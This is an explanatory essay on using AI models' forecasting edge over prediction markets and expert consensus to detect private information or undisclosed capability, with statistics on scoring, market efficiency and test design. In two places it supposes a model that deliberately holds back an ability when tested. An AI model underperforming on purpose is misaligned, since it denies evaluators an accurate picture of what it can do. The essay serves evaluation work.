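# Detecting hidden or superhuman knowledge in AI models by their edge over markets and expert consensus

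## The question and the terms it needs

Prediction markets are exchanges where people buy and sell contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Researchers now compare AI systems' forecasts with the prices on these exchanges and with the forecasts of panels of skilled humans. An AI system that keeps beating both may have information that the traders and experts lack, or an ability that its developer has not reported. It is an open question whether such an edge could be used to detect either one, and the answer depends mostly on what else could have produced the edge.

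In a simple example, a contract pays $1 if an event happens by the end of the month, and it trades at 60 cents, which most people read as a 60% chance. A language model given the same question on the same day puts the chance at 80%, and the event happens. Forecasts like these are usually compared by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. The market scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the model scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The model's edge is how much better it scores than a stated comparator on the same questions at the same time, which here is 0.12. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for testing AI agents against market prices, works through the same numbers.

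That 0.12 is very weak evidence. If the market was right that the true chance was 60%, the event happens six times in ten, and each time the model beats the market even though its forecast was 20 points off. The other four times, the model scores 0.64 against the market's 0.36, an edge of −0.28. The model therefore loses an average of 0.04 per question. If the true chance was 80%, the same calculation gives an average gain of 0.04. An evaluator wants to know whether the average is +0.04 or −0.04, but the edge on a single question can only be +0.12 or −0.28. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after seeing the event happen, raise the probability that the model's was right from 50% to about 57%.

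A long run of forecasts is better evidence than a single one. Suppose a market gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 60% chance and a model gives each 80%. About 60 of them will happen if the market is right, and about 80 if the model is. Chance seldom produces a gap that wide, though smaller edges take many more questions to detect. In human forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, researchers picked out each year's best performers and put them together in teams. If those people had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that it held up two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. That makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show what the good forecasters had that the others lacked.

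### What the score rewards

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasters, who could otherwise do well by "playing the system" instead of saying what they thought. The original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on the modern scale.

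A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events it puts at 70%, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. In Brier's table of ten forecasts it rained three times, so forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale, where lower is better, it would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet periods from dry ones to some extent, scored about 0.10.

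Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that forecasters' scores can be compared directly only if they cover exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. For example, someone forecasting rain in a desert can outscore someone forecasting rain in Scotland while knowing less about weather.

### Markets and experts as comparators

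A market price is usually read as a probability, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance that the event will happen (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies buy, those who think it is less likely sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. In 2004, the economist Charles Manski asked what justified this reading.

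Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which a trader has wealth y and believes the event has probability q. If traders value money logarithmically (an extra dollar matters less the richer they are), then at price π this trader buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, and sells when that number is negative. Demand rises linearly with belief, so purchases equal sales only when the price is the traders' average belief. If wealth and belief are correlated, the price is instead the average belief weighted by wealth.

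Manski's example assumes traders who care only about expected profit and therefore stake all their money whenever their belief differs from the price. At 60 cents, a dollar buys 1.67 contracts on the "yes" side and 2.5 on the "no" side. If traders are equally rich, the two sides balance when 60% of them are buyers. The price then shows only that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, and their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that this is the extreme case. With more ordinary attitudes to risk and moderately spread beliefs, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief, with the largest gaps near 0 and 1.

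Traders can be wrong on average. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes over 353 million trades on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Political prices were too close to 50%. When a political contract on Kalshi traded at 70 cents a week before its end, the event had roughly an 83% chance of happening. By the same conversion, the 60-cent contract in the opening case would imply a chance nearer 68%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports prices on Kalshi match the real frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but depart sharply from them as the end approaches.

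The significance of beating a market also depends on its liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. A trader who spots a wrong price can make substantial money by correcting it in a liquid market but little in a thin one, where the price may be whatever the last two traders agreed on. Half of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. A model that beats the market may therefore have beaten thousands of well-funded traders or only a few hobbyists.

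The other common comparator is a panel of people, either specialists in the subject or superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, which won the intelligence community's competition four years in a row, superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of each year's participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists and superforecasters on 38 questions about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and found them about equally accurate overall. AI systems may now be about as accurate as superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

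### What an edge might reveal

"Hidden knowledge" can mean several things, and a test that suits one may miss another. A model may reason better than people do from public news, polls and company reports. Or it may have private information, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that are not public when it makes the forecast. For example, a model that has seen an unannounced merger agreement can predict the merger without any forecasting skill.

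Undisclosed capability concerns what the model can do rather than which facts it has. The developer may not have reported how well the model forecasts, perhaps because nobody there checked. Or the model may have the ability but not show it when tested. A test that looks for an edge would miss this second case, because a model that holds back has no edge on the test. An evaluator would notice only if the same model did better elsewhere, such as in a trading account.

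A model could get private information in several ways, of which training data is the hardest to inspect. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model supposedly has no information, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the date may cover only the main body of training text. Preference ratings that the developer later collects from users can add small amounts of newer information. Unpublished documents in the training data could add private facts in the same way.

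Connected tools can give a model private information more directly. An assistant with access to a company's sales database can read the quarter's revenue before shareholders do. Users also supply documents, including contracts and draft announcements. Developers supply information too, starting with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The inauguration was public knowledge, but a system prompt could also contain the developer's private launch schedule, which could help the model forecast Polymarket contracts on technology launches.

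### A test without an answer key

The answers to an ordinary exam already exist, so they can get into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. An exam also can't easily measure knowledge beyond what its examiners have, which is a serious limit when looking for superhuman ability. Questions about the future avoid both problems. An outcome that does not exist yet cannot leak, and the examiner can check whether an event happened without being cleverer than the model. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the first of these reasons for building ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts that uses only questions about future events.

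In a forward test, researchers record forecasts, wait for the events and then score them. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but the wait can last months or years. Researchers who want results sooner run a backtest instead, using questions whose outcomes they already know but the model is supposed not to know. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on the published claims that AI matches superforecasters, since they rest on backtests and many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaked information.

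### Five explanations of an edge

An edge found in a test has five possible explanations: luck, leakage, a weak comparator, better reasoning from public facts, and private information. More than one can contribute to the same result.

The more forecasters are tested, the more will pass by luck. If 500 forecasters with no edge each take a test that such a forecaster has a 5% chance of passing, about 25 will pass. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, allowed for this on ForecastBench, which had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and found none that beat the market price they were given. A forecaster can also improve its chance of ranking first by taking a deliberate risk. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting the US politics of 2025 from 2023, with the presidential election a coin toss. A forecaster that picks a winner and bases every other forecast on that guess has an even chance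 of an excellent score on the whole set, and so a better chance of first place than a calibrated rival. When hundreds of questions depend on one election, the number of independent tests is closer to one than to hundreds.

Leakage is any route by which the answer, or news from after the forecast date, reaches the forecaster. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a legitimate forecast as one that uses only information available before the moment of decision. They distinguish later facts that slip into the inputs from outcomes that the model absorbed in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) has an example of the second kind, in which a model is given a statement that the US Federal Reserve issued in 2021 and asked where inflation is heading. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, the model can remember that inflation rose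 without inferring anything from the statement. Private information differs from leakage in its timing, because the merger agreement already existed when the model made its forecast, although the public had not seen it.

A comparator can be weak without anyone noticing. ForecastBench gives some contestants a market price along with the question, and this price is typically ten days old by the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that several models more or less copied it, and noted that a model could do better just by looking up the current price. Such a model would have an edge over the shown price, but that edge would come entirely from ten days of other people's trading. Human comparators also become outdated. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench measures new AI systems against superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter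 because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Better reasoning from public facts may just be ordinary insight applied more widely or more consistently. *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes an AI trading agent whose arguments were sound, but a person could have produced them given time. Any edge it had came from applying ordinary insight to thousands of contracts, far more than a person could follow. Mellers and colleagues studied why training, teamwork and grouping top performers together had made human forecasters more accurate. They found that over half of the improvement came from less noise, meaning less random scatter in the judgments, and the rest from less bias and more information. A model could likewise beat a panel of experts by making less noisy judgments, even if it knew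 nothing the experts didn't.

An evaluator cannot detect private information, the last of the five, from the score alone. If the event happens, a model that gave 80% based on published polls gets 0.04, and so does a model that gave 80% because of a confidential email. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to look at other evidence, such as which documents each model had access to and which questions it did well on.

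## What beating a market or an expert consensus would prove

Financial economists faced the same problem decades ago when they studied mutual funds. If a fund keeps beating the stock market, its managers may know something other investors don't, or they may draw better conclusions from what everyone knows. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, recognized both possibilities, calling the first "monopolistic access to specific information" and the second "keener insight". The theory of efficient markets narrows down the possible explanations, but only for someone who accepts its assumptions.

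### Efficient with respect to which information?

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. Competition among traders is the reason to expect this. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, traders who see a sign that an asset's future value will be high buy it, bidding up the price until it reflects that sign.

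Fama thought the claim that prices fully reflect available information was too general to test, and he distinguished three versions of it. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as company reports and announcements. The strong form adds information that only a few people have.

If we ignore interest, fees and attitudes to risk, a prediction market is efficient with respect to some body of information when a contract's price π is the best probability anyone could work out from that information. If a model uses the same information but makes a different forecast p, its average edge in Brier score is −(p − π)², which is a loss. A forecaster with a positive average edge must therefore be using something that the price doesn't reflect.

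If only the weak form of the efficient-market hypothesis holds, a model could beat the market using public information, such as that morning's news. Under the semi-strong form, the price already reflects public information and every conclusion that follows from it, so a lasting edge points to private information. If the semi-strong form fails, the edge may come from better reasoning. Under the strong form, no real edge is possible because the price also reflects private information, such as the contents of a stolen merger agreement.

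The strong form is false. Fama cites research by Myron Scholes, who found that prices fell by 1–2% on average after sales of large blocks of existing shares. The falls were by far the largest when the seller was the company or one of its officers, who evidently knew something bad that the public didn't.

The semi-strong form has a better record. Ray Ball and Philip Brown studied the annual earnings announcements of 261 large firms between 1946 and 1966, and concluded that investors had anticipated 85–90% of the information in an announcement by the month it was made. In 1970 Fama saw no important evidence against this form, but later researchers found some. Franzoni's lecture slides, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), describe how share prices kept drifting upward after surprisingly good earnings and downward after surprisingly bad ones, as if investors had underreacted to public news.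 The drift has diminished in recent years.

A more recent result suggests that investors left a lot of public information unused. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes an experiment in which Ed deHaan of Stanford and colleagues trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 variables that any fund manager could have looked up. The model then adjusted the holdings of about 3,300 mutual funds once a quarter in a simulation of 1990 to 2020. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter on average, and the model's adjustments added another $17.1 million. It relied mostly on simple facts such as a company's size and how heavily its shares traded. DeHaan's explanation is that public data are free to obtain but expensive to process.

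If that is right, a model can have a large edge without private information. But the experiment was a backtest that gave one investor in the 1990s a tool nobody else had, and its trades never moved a real price. Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, gives an example of how far actual returns can fall short of simulated ones. The stocks that the research firm Value Line ranked highest returned 16.9% a year between 1984 and mid-1990, while Value Line's own fund, which specialised in those stocks, returned 12.7%.

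### Every test is a test of two things

To show that a fund earned too much, an economist first has to say how much it should have earned for the risks it took. Any test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of some model of fair returns. If a fund appears to have an edge, the market could be inefficient or the model could be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem and considers it a more serious obstacle than uncertainty about trading costs.

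The choice of benchmark can change the sign of a result. Richard Ippolito examined 143 mutual funds over 1965–1984 and found that they beat their benchmark by 0.83% a year, which suggested that their managers had private information. His benchmark combined Treasury bills with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Edwin Elton and colleagues reexamined the same years using a benchmark that also included bonds and the shares of smaller companies, because funds held those too. Against this benchmark, mutual funds fell short by 1.1% a year. Small companies' shares had done well in the period, so a fund that owned some could beat Ippolito's benchmark even if its manager had no private information.

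Prediction markets have a simpler version of the problem, because an evaluator has to treat prices as probabilities. Suppose an event is practically certain to happen, but not for a year, and the exchange pays no interest on the money tied up in a contract. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should offer much more than 95 cents for a contract that pays $1. A model that forecasts 99% will outscore the price, but only because the price is discounted for interest. Similarly, Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%, so a model could gain an edge there by moving every price further from 50%, without knowing anything about politics. An evaluator can guard against both problems by correcting the prices before measuring the model's edge over them.

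Short periods also help. According to Franzoni, stocks return only about 0.04% on an average day, so the choice of model for fair returns hardly matters for price movements over a few days. Interest likewise hardly matters on a contract that settles this week. Trading profits are a poor substitute for forecasting scores, though, because a trader can make money without forecasting accurately.

### Some edge is pay for research

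Even a well-functioning market should leave something for a diligent forecaster to find. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, imagine an asset whose payoff has two parts. Traders can pay for research that reveals one part in advance, but nobody can know the other. Some traders buy the research, while the rest try to infer its findings from the price.

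If the price revealed everything that some traders learned from research, each of them could stop paying for research and do just as well by watching the price. They would all stop, but then the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by researching again. The market can't settle in either state. It can settle if random changes in supply also move the price, because traders who only watch the price can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Traders who do research then keep an advantage, and others join them until the advantage only just covers the cost of the research.

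In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked case, the share of the researchers' knowledge that shows up in the price (the squared correlation between the two) is 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n, as long as some traders do research and others don't. Here c is the cost of research, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is how much the payoff varies for knowable reasons relative to unknowable ones. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price captures about 89% of what research could reveal. Halving the cost raises that to about 95%. The amount of random variation in supply does not affect this share, because more variation makes research more profitable, which attracts just enough extra researchers to compensate. Grossman and Stiglitz also argue that markets where prices reveal nearly everything will be thin, since traders who agree have little reason to trade, so a thin market is not always a weak comparator.

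A wrong price can persist if correcting it costs more than it earns. If finding one takes a day of reading and would earn $40, a professional will leave it alone. A language model can do the reading for much less, so it will find many such prices without any hidden knowledge. This edge should shrink as other traders buy similar models. Timmermann and Granger, in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that stable forecasting patterns "self-destruct" once investors discover them. An edge that lasts for years after everyone has access to comparable models would be harder to explain by the low cost of reading.

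### Efficiency as a property of minds

AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from prices to minds. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent AI might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But you shouldn't expect its guess to be 10% too high, because the AI could use any reasoning that led you to expect that, and would already have corrected its guess.

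The article's main analogy is prices in heavily traded markets. Share prices often turn out to be wrong, but someone who claims to know which large companies will move by 10% next month, and in which direction, is almost certainly mistaken. In these terms, an AI system that beats a market has shown that the market isn't efficient relative to the AI, but not that the AI is efficient relative to the market. Suppose the model's forecasts have an average squared error of 0.02 against the true probabilities, the market price has an error of 0.03, and the two sets of errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. Averaging the forecast and the price then reduces the error to (0.02 + 0.03)/4 = 0.0125, so anyone who can see the price can improve on the model's forecasts, even though the model beats the market.

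Efficiency in every domain at once is a much stronger assumption. A commenter on the Arbital article objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on it, because people usually have in mind systems that are "smarter in some ways than humans". The commenter doesn't think the safety problem changes much at the point where a system becomes smarter in every way. Someone replying agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but still expects it from enough cognitive power.

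The objection matters for detection because forecasting ability varies by subject. Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst that beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices (*From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*). Its advantage was larger where information was transparent and plentiful, but humans remained competitive where the forecast depended on institutional knowledge, such as the nature of a firm's intangible assets. An edge in forecasting company earnings is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would forecast coups or clinical trial results.

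### Why a consensus is easier to beat than a price

Experts usually have no money staked on the view they share. A single trader who learns that a drug trial has failed can keep selling contracts on the drug's approval until the price falls or the trader runs out of money. But if ten experts answer a survey about the approval, and one who knows about the failure says 2% while the other nine say 50%, the median is still 50%. The argument that beating a semi-strong efficient market is evidence of private information relies on traders who can move the price this way, and a survey has no equivalent.

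The Arbital article describes a similar failure in companies. A share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive, even though investors had known for years that the executive was a bad choice. The executive stayed because investors couldn't profit from correcting the mistake. An expert panel can stay wrong for the same reason, and a consensus published in an annual survey or official guideline may also be months out of date.

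Experts sometimes state their consensus in words, and whether a model has an edge can then depend on how the evaluator converts those words to a probability. Suppose experts call an event "likely", a model gives it 80%, and it happens. The model's squared error is 0.04. If the evaluator takes "likely" to mean 60%, the experts' error is 0.16 and the model has an edge. At 85%, their error falls to about 0.02, which is better than the model's. Tournaments that collect and score experts' probabilities avoid this problem and also give the experts a reason to update.

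### Weighing the five explanations

Suppose a model takes a forecasting test against market prices. It would pass by luck 5% of the time if it had no real edge, and 80% of the time if it had an edge from any of the other four sources. For simplicity, the example assumes that only one explanation can be true. The starting probabilities below are invented, but an evaluator needs some estimate of them to draw any conclusion.

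| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck (no real edge) | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| Leakage | 12% | 80% | 30% |
| Weak comparator | 12% | 80% | 30% |
| Better reasoning | 10% | 80% | 25% |
| Private information | 2% | 80% | 5% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting probability times the chance of passing, divided by the total of those products, 0.32. Luck falls from 64% to 10%. The other four explanations grow by the same factor, so better reasoning is still five times as likely as private information, and a longer test doesn't change that ratio. If luck would produce a pass only once in a thousand tries, private information rises to about 5.5%, and it can never go above 5.6% (2 parts in 36) however many questions the evaluator adds.

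Someone who fully believes the semi-strong form can conclude much more. In a forward test against the current price of a liquid market, they can assign zero probability to leakage, a weak comparator and better reasoning. If private information still starts at 2% and luck at 98%, one pass raises the probability of private information to about 25%, and a pass on the stricter, one-in-a-thousand test raises it to 94%. The case for private information therefore depends almost entirely on the belief that prices already reflect all public information, which deHaan's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

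Without that belief, the evaluator needs observations that are more likely under some explanations than others. Suppose the edge exists only on questions about companies whose unpublished files the model could read. If that pattern would appear 60% of the time under private information and 5% of the time under each of the alternatives, observing it raises the probability of private information from 5% to about 39%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about 88%.

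Timing can provide such an observation. An edge from leakage should disappear in a forward test, and an edge over an outdated price should disappear when the evaluator uses the price at the moment of the forecast. An edge from private information should end when the facts come out. Franzoni notes that share prices tend to start rising several days before good news but reach their new level only on the announcement, so insiders have an advantage until then. However, timing can wrongly suggest private information, because a skilled analyst who predicts earnings from public data is also proved right on announcement day.

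The topics on which a model does well can also help show whether its edge comes from better reasoning or from nonpublic information. If Cao and colleagues' results carry over to other systems, better reasoning should help most where there are many public documents. Doing best where there are almost none, and only for a handful of companies, suggests instead that the model has nonpublic information.

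Access to sources is probably the most useful of these, because an evaluator can vary it. An evaluator can run the same model on the same questions with and without a set of documents, whereas nobody can make a human trader forget a conversation. This doesn't work for facts that the model absorbed in training. Franzoni quotes Burton Malkiel's definition that a market is efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to everyone would leave prices unchanged. This suggests another approach, in which an evaluator publishes a model's argument along with the public documents behind it. If the price moves, traders may have missed an inference, or they may just be deferring to the model.

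### Why the absence of an edge shows little

Once an evaluator has ruled out luck, an edge shows that the model has some advantage over the comparator, though this may only be access to a more recent price. The lack of an edge is much harder to interpret. A model may have read a confidential earnings report and still gain nothing from it, because investors had already guessed most of the contents, as Ball and Brown found they usually do, or because insiders had traded on the news and moved the price. The model may also fail to connect the report with the question, or deliberately hold back.

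Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has private information. Few of the test questions concern that information, so the model would pass 10% of the time if it had the information and 5% of the time if it didn't. A pass would raise the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 33%, while a failure would lower it only to 19%.

The mutual fund studies show how an average can hide private information. Michael Jensen examined 115 funds over 1955–1964 and found that, before expenses, their returns were almost exactly what the benchmark predicted. He took this as strong evidence that fund managers had no special information. But Fama notes that in Scholes's data on large share sales, prices fell most after sales by insiders and second most after sales by investment companies, a group that includes mutual funds. Some funds may have had private information, but too rarely for it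 to show up in ten years of returns.

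## How many forecasts a test needs

The number of questions a forecasting test needs depends on how large the model's edge is relative to the luck in each outcome. A test with too few questions can miss hidden knowledge, just as ten years of returns can be too short a record to show that a fund manager has private information.

Let b be the market price, p the model's forecast and x the outcome (1 or 0). The model's edge on one question is (b − x)² − (p − x)², which simplifies to b² − p² + 2(p − b)x. If the event's true probability is q, the edge averages (b − q)² − (p − q)². Only the term 2(p − b)x depends on the outcome, so the edge's standard deviation, its typical distance from that average, is 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)).

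Suppose the market gives an event a 40% chance, the model gives it 50%, and the true probability is 50%. The model's average edge is 0.01, and the standard deviation on a single question is 0.1, ten times as large. Averaging over n independent questions reduces the standard error to 0.1/√n.

In a conventional two-sided 5% test, the evaluator concludes that the model and the market differ if the average edge is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true edge must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, 0.84 beyond the threshold. If the true edge is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the edge per question is 0.1, the test needs n = (2.80 × 0.1/0.01)², or about 785 questions.

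Many tests are much shorter. Over 50 such questions, the market would outscore this perfect forecaster 24% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives the same figure for a noisy forecaster beating a perfect one in a 50-question tournament. Short tests also exaggerate the measured edges of models that pass. To pass on 50 questions, the model needs a measured average edge of at least 0.028, nearly three times its true edge.

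Luck affects the result less when the odds are lopsided. If the true chance is 10% and the price is 20%, a perfect forecast still has an average edge of 0.01, but the standard deviation falls to 0.06, so about 280 questions are enough.

### What happens when the edge halves

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made a similar calculation for Foresight Arena. They assumed a one-sided 5% test, which checks only whether a model is better than the market. They also assumed that the model always disagrees with the market price by 15 points and that each event has a true chance of 50%. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 questions, or 50 rounds of seven, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many.

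The factor of four comes from holding the disagreements at 15 points. Each question's variance depends on the size of the disagreement, so it stays the same when the edge halves. A forecaster who is exactly right has an edge of (b − p)², so a smaller edge means smaller disagreements. Halving the edge then also halves the variance, and the number of questions only doubles. The table uses Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's one-sided test for both cases.

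| Average edge | Questions if disagreements stay at 15 points | Questions if forecasts are exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 (disagreements of 14 points) |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 (10 points) |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 (7 points) |

The middle column describes a model that overreacts, so that only a share k of its disagreement with the price is justified. Then q = b + k(p − b), and the model's average edge is (2k − 1)(b − p)², which means it does worse than the market if k is below half. With 15-point disagreements, an edge of 0.01 means about 72% of each disagreement is justified.

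If the true probability is exactly halfway between the market price and the model's forecast, the model's edge is zero even though it has information that the price doesn't reflect. This happens, for example, when the price is 50%, the forecast is 70% and the true probability is 60%. An evaluator can detect that information by also scoring forecasts moved halfway toward the price, provided the decision to do so is made before seeing any outcomes.

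Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect real edges over busy markets to be small, around 0.01 to 0.03. They simulated 50 rounds with three agents whose forecasts were based on the true probabilities plus some error. The agents' edges were 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically significant. Detecting edges of 0.003 to 0.008 would take 2,200 to 15,500 questions.

### Bold disagreements carry most of the evidence

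For a forecaster who is exactly right about events near 50%, the two-sided calculation requires the squared disagreements to add up to about 7.85, counting 10 points as 0.1. That takes 785 disagreements of 10 points, 196 of 20 points, or almost 20,000 of 2 points.

A typical set of forecasts might include 80 questions on which the model is within 2 points of the price and 20 on which it differs by 15. Those 20 contribute 93% of the total, so the evaluator could drop the other 80 and lose very little. When a model copies the price, its edge is zero whatever the outcome, so the question provides no evidence.

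Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which a model substantially disagrees with the market. This is a good suggestion because a perfect forecaster's average edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to it. They are wrong, by their own formula, that the restriction would shrink the standard error. The evaluator should fix the cutoff for disagreement in advance, because it would be easy to pick one afterward that keeps the lucky forecasts.

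Overconfidence also hurts a model's score most when its forecasts are bold. A model that has knowledge about a few questions but makes bold guesses on others can score worse than the market overall.

### Questions that share an outcome

These numbers all assume that the questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider this assumption reasonable for markets on varied topics, but they note that several contracts on the same election would violate it. If questions come in groups of m and the edges within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average edge rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 350 questions in groups of seven with a correlation of 0.14, the factor is 1.84, so the test is only as informative as about 190 independent questions. The power to detect an edge of 0.02 in Foresight Arena would fall from 80% to about 58%.

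When the outcomes of two questions are correlated, the model's edges on them rise and fall together only if it disagrees with both prices in the same direction, because the outcome enters each edge through the term 2(p − b)x. A model that is more optimistic than the market about one party's chances in seven states has in effect made one large bet. If it is more optimistic in four states and less optimistic in three, much of the shared luck cancels out.

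Repeated forecasts of the same event can make a data set look much larger than it is. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether English-language news made four models expect more Russian advances in Ukraine. They collected about 93,000 predictions on 111 Polymarket contracts. The models forecast each contract many times over overlapping periods, so the researchers treated the contract, not the prediction, as the independent unit.

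That left 65 units for the questions about territory. With 80% power, the researchers could detect only effects of at least 0.35 standard deviations. A perfect forecaster would have to disagree with the price by 35 points every time to have an edge that large on even-odds questions. Only three of the 65 contracts resolved "yes", too few to judge the models against actual outcomes. The researchers mostly compared forecasts with later market prices instead, so their results measure how far the forecasts were from the market, which doesn't establish how accurate they were.

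### Many models and many tests

Evaluators usually test more than one model. The simplest adjustment for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Khandoga and colleagues applied it to eight tests. By the power formula, this raises the smallest effect they could reliably detect from 0.35 to about 0.44 standard deviations.

Each of ForecastBench's 527 entrants would have to pass at a threshold of about 0.01%. The perfect forecaster with 10-point disagreements would then need about 2,250 questions instead of 785. Testing hundreds of models therefore makes the test only about three times as long, because the probability of getting a score by luck falls quickly as the score rises.

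The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false pass, which can be stricter than necessary. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a method that instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are due to luck. The evaluator ranks the models by p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model had no edge), from smallest to largest. The evaluator then finds the last model whose p-value is no larger than its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests, and passes that model and every one ranked before it.

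Suppose ten models have p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.014, 0.03 and six values above 0.05. Bonferroni passes only the first, because its threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure passes the first three, because 0.014 is below 3 × 0.05/10 = 0.015 and no later value meets its own threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, is suitable for choosing which models to investigate further, when a false lead only adds some work. An evaluator should use the stricter Bonferroni test before accusing a particular developer of concealing a capability.

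Neither correction helps if the evaluator forgets how many tests there were. Suppose 500 forecasters with no edge and independent results each answer 350 even-odds questions, always disagreeing with the price by 15 points. The best of them will typically show an edge of about 0.024, more than the 0.02 that Foresight Arena is designed to detect. The same happens when someone tries many prompts, subjects or time periods and reports the most impressive one. Evaluators can avoid this by picking the winner on one set of questions and testing it on new ones. The second test needs no correction because it has only one candidate.

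### Testing by betting

Ordinary tests also assume that the evaluator chose the number of questions in advance. Someone watching a leaderboard may be tempted to stop when a model is ahead. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. An evaluator who runs a 5% test after every question will eventually get a significant result, even from a model with no edge.

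Testing by betting avoids this problem. The evaluator gives the model an imaginary dollar and lets it bet at market prices, never risking more than it has. If the prices are right, every bet is fair, so the model's expected wealth can't exceed $1 however it bets and whenever it stops. If it stops as soon as it has $20, and the probability of ever getting there is c, its expected wealth is at least $20c, so c can be at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. The bound covers the whole history of the bets, so the evaluator can check the model's wealth every day and stop at any time.

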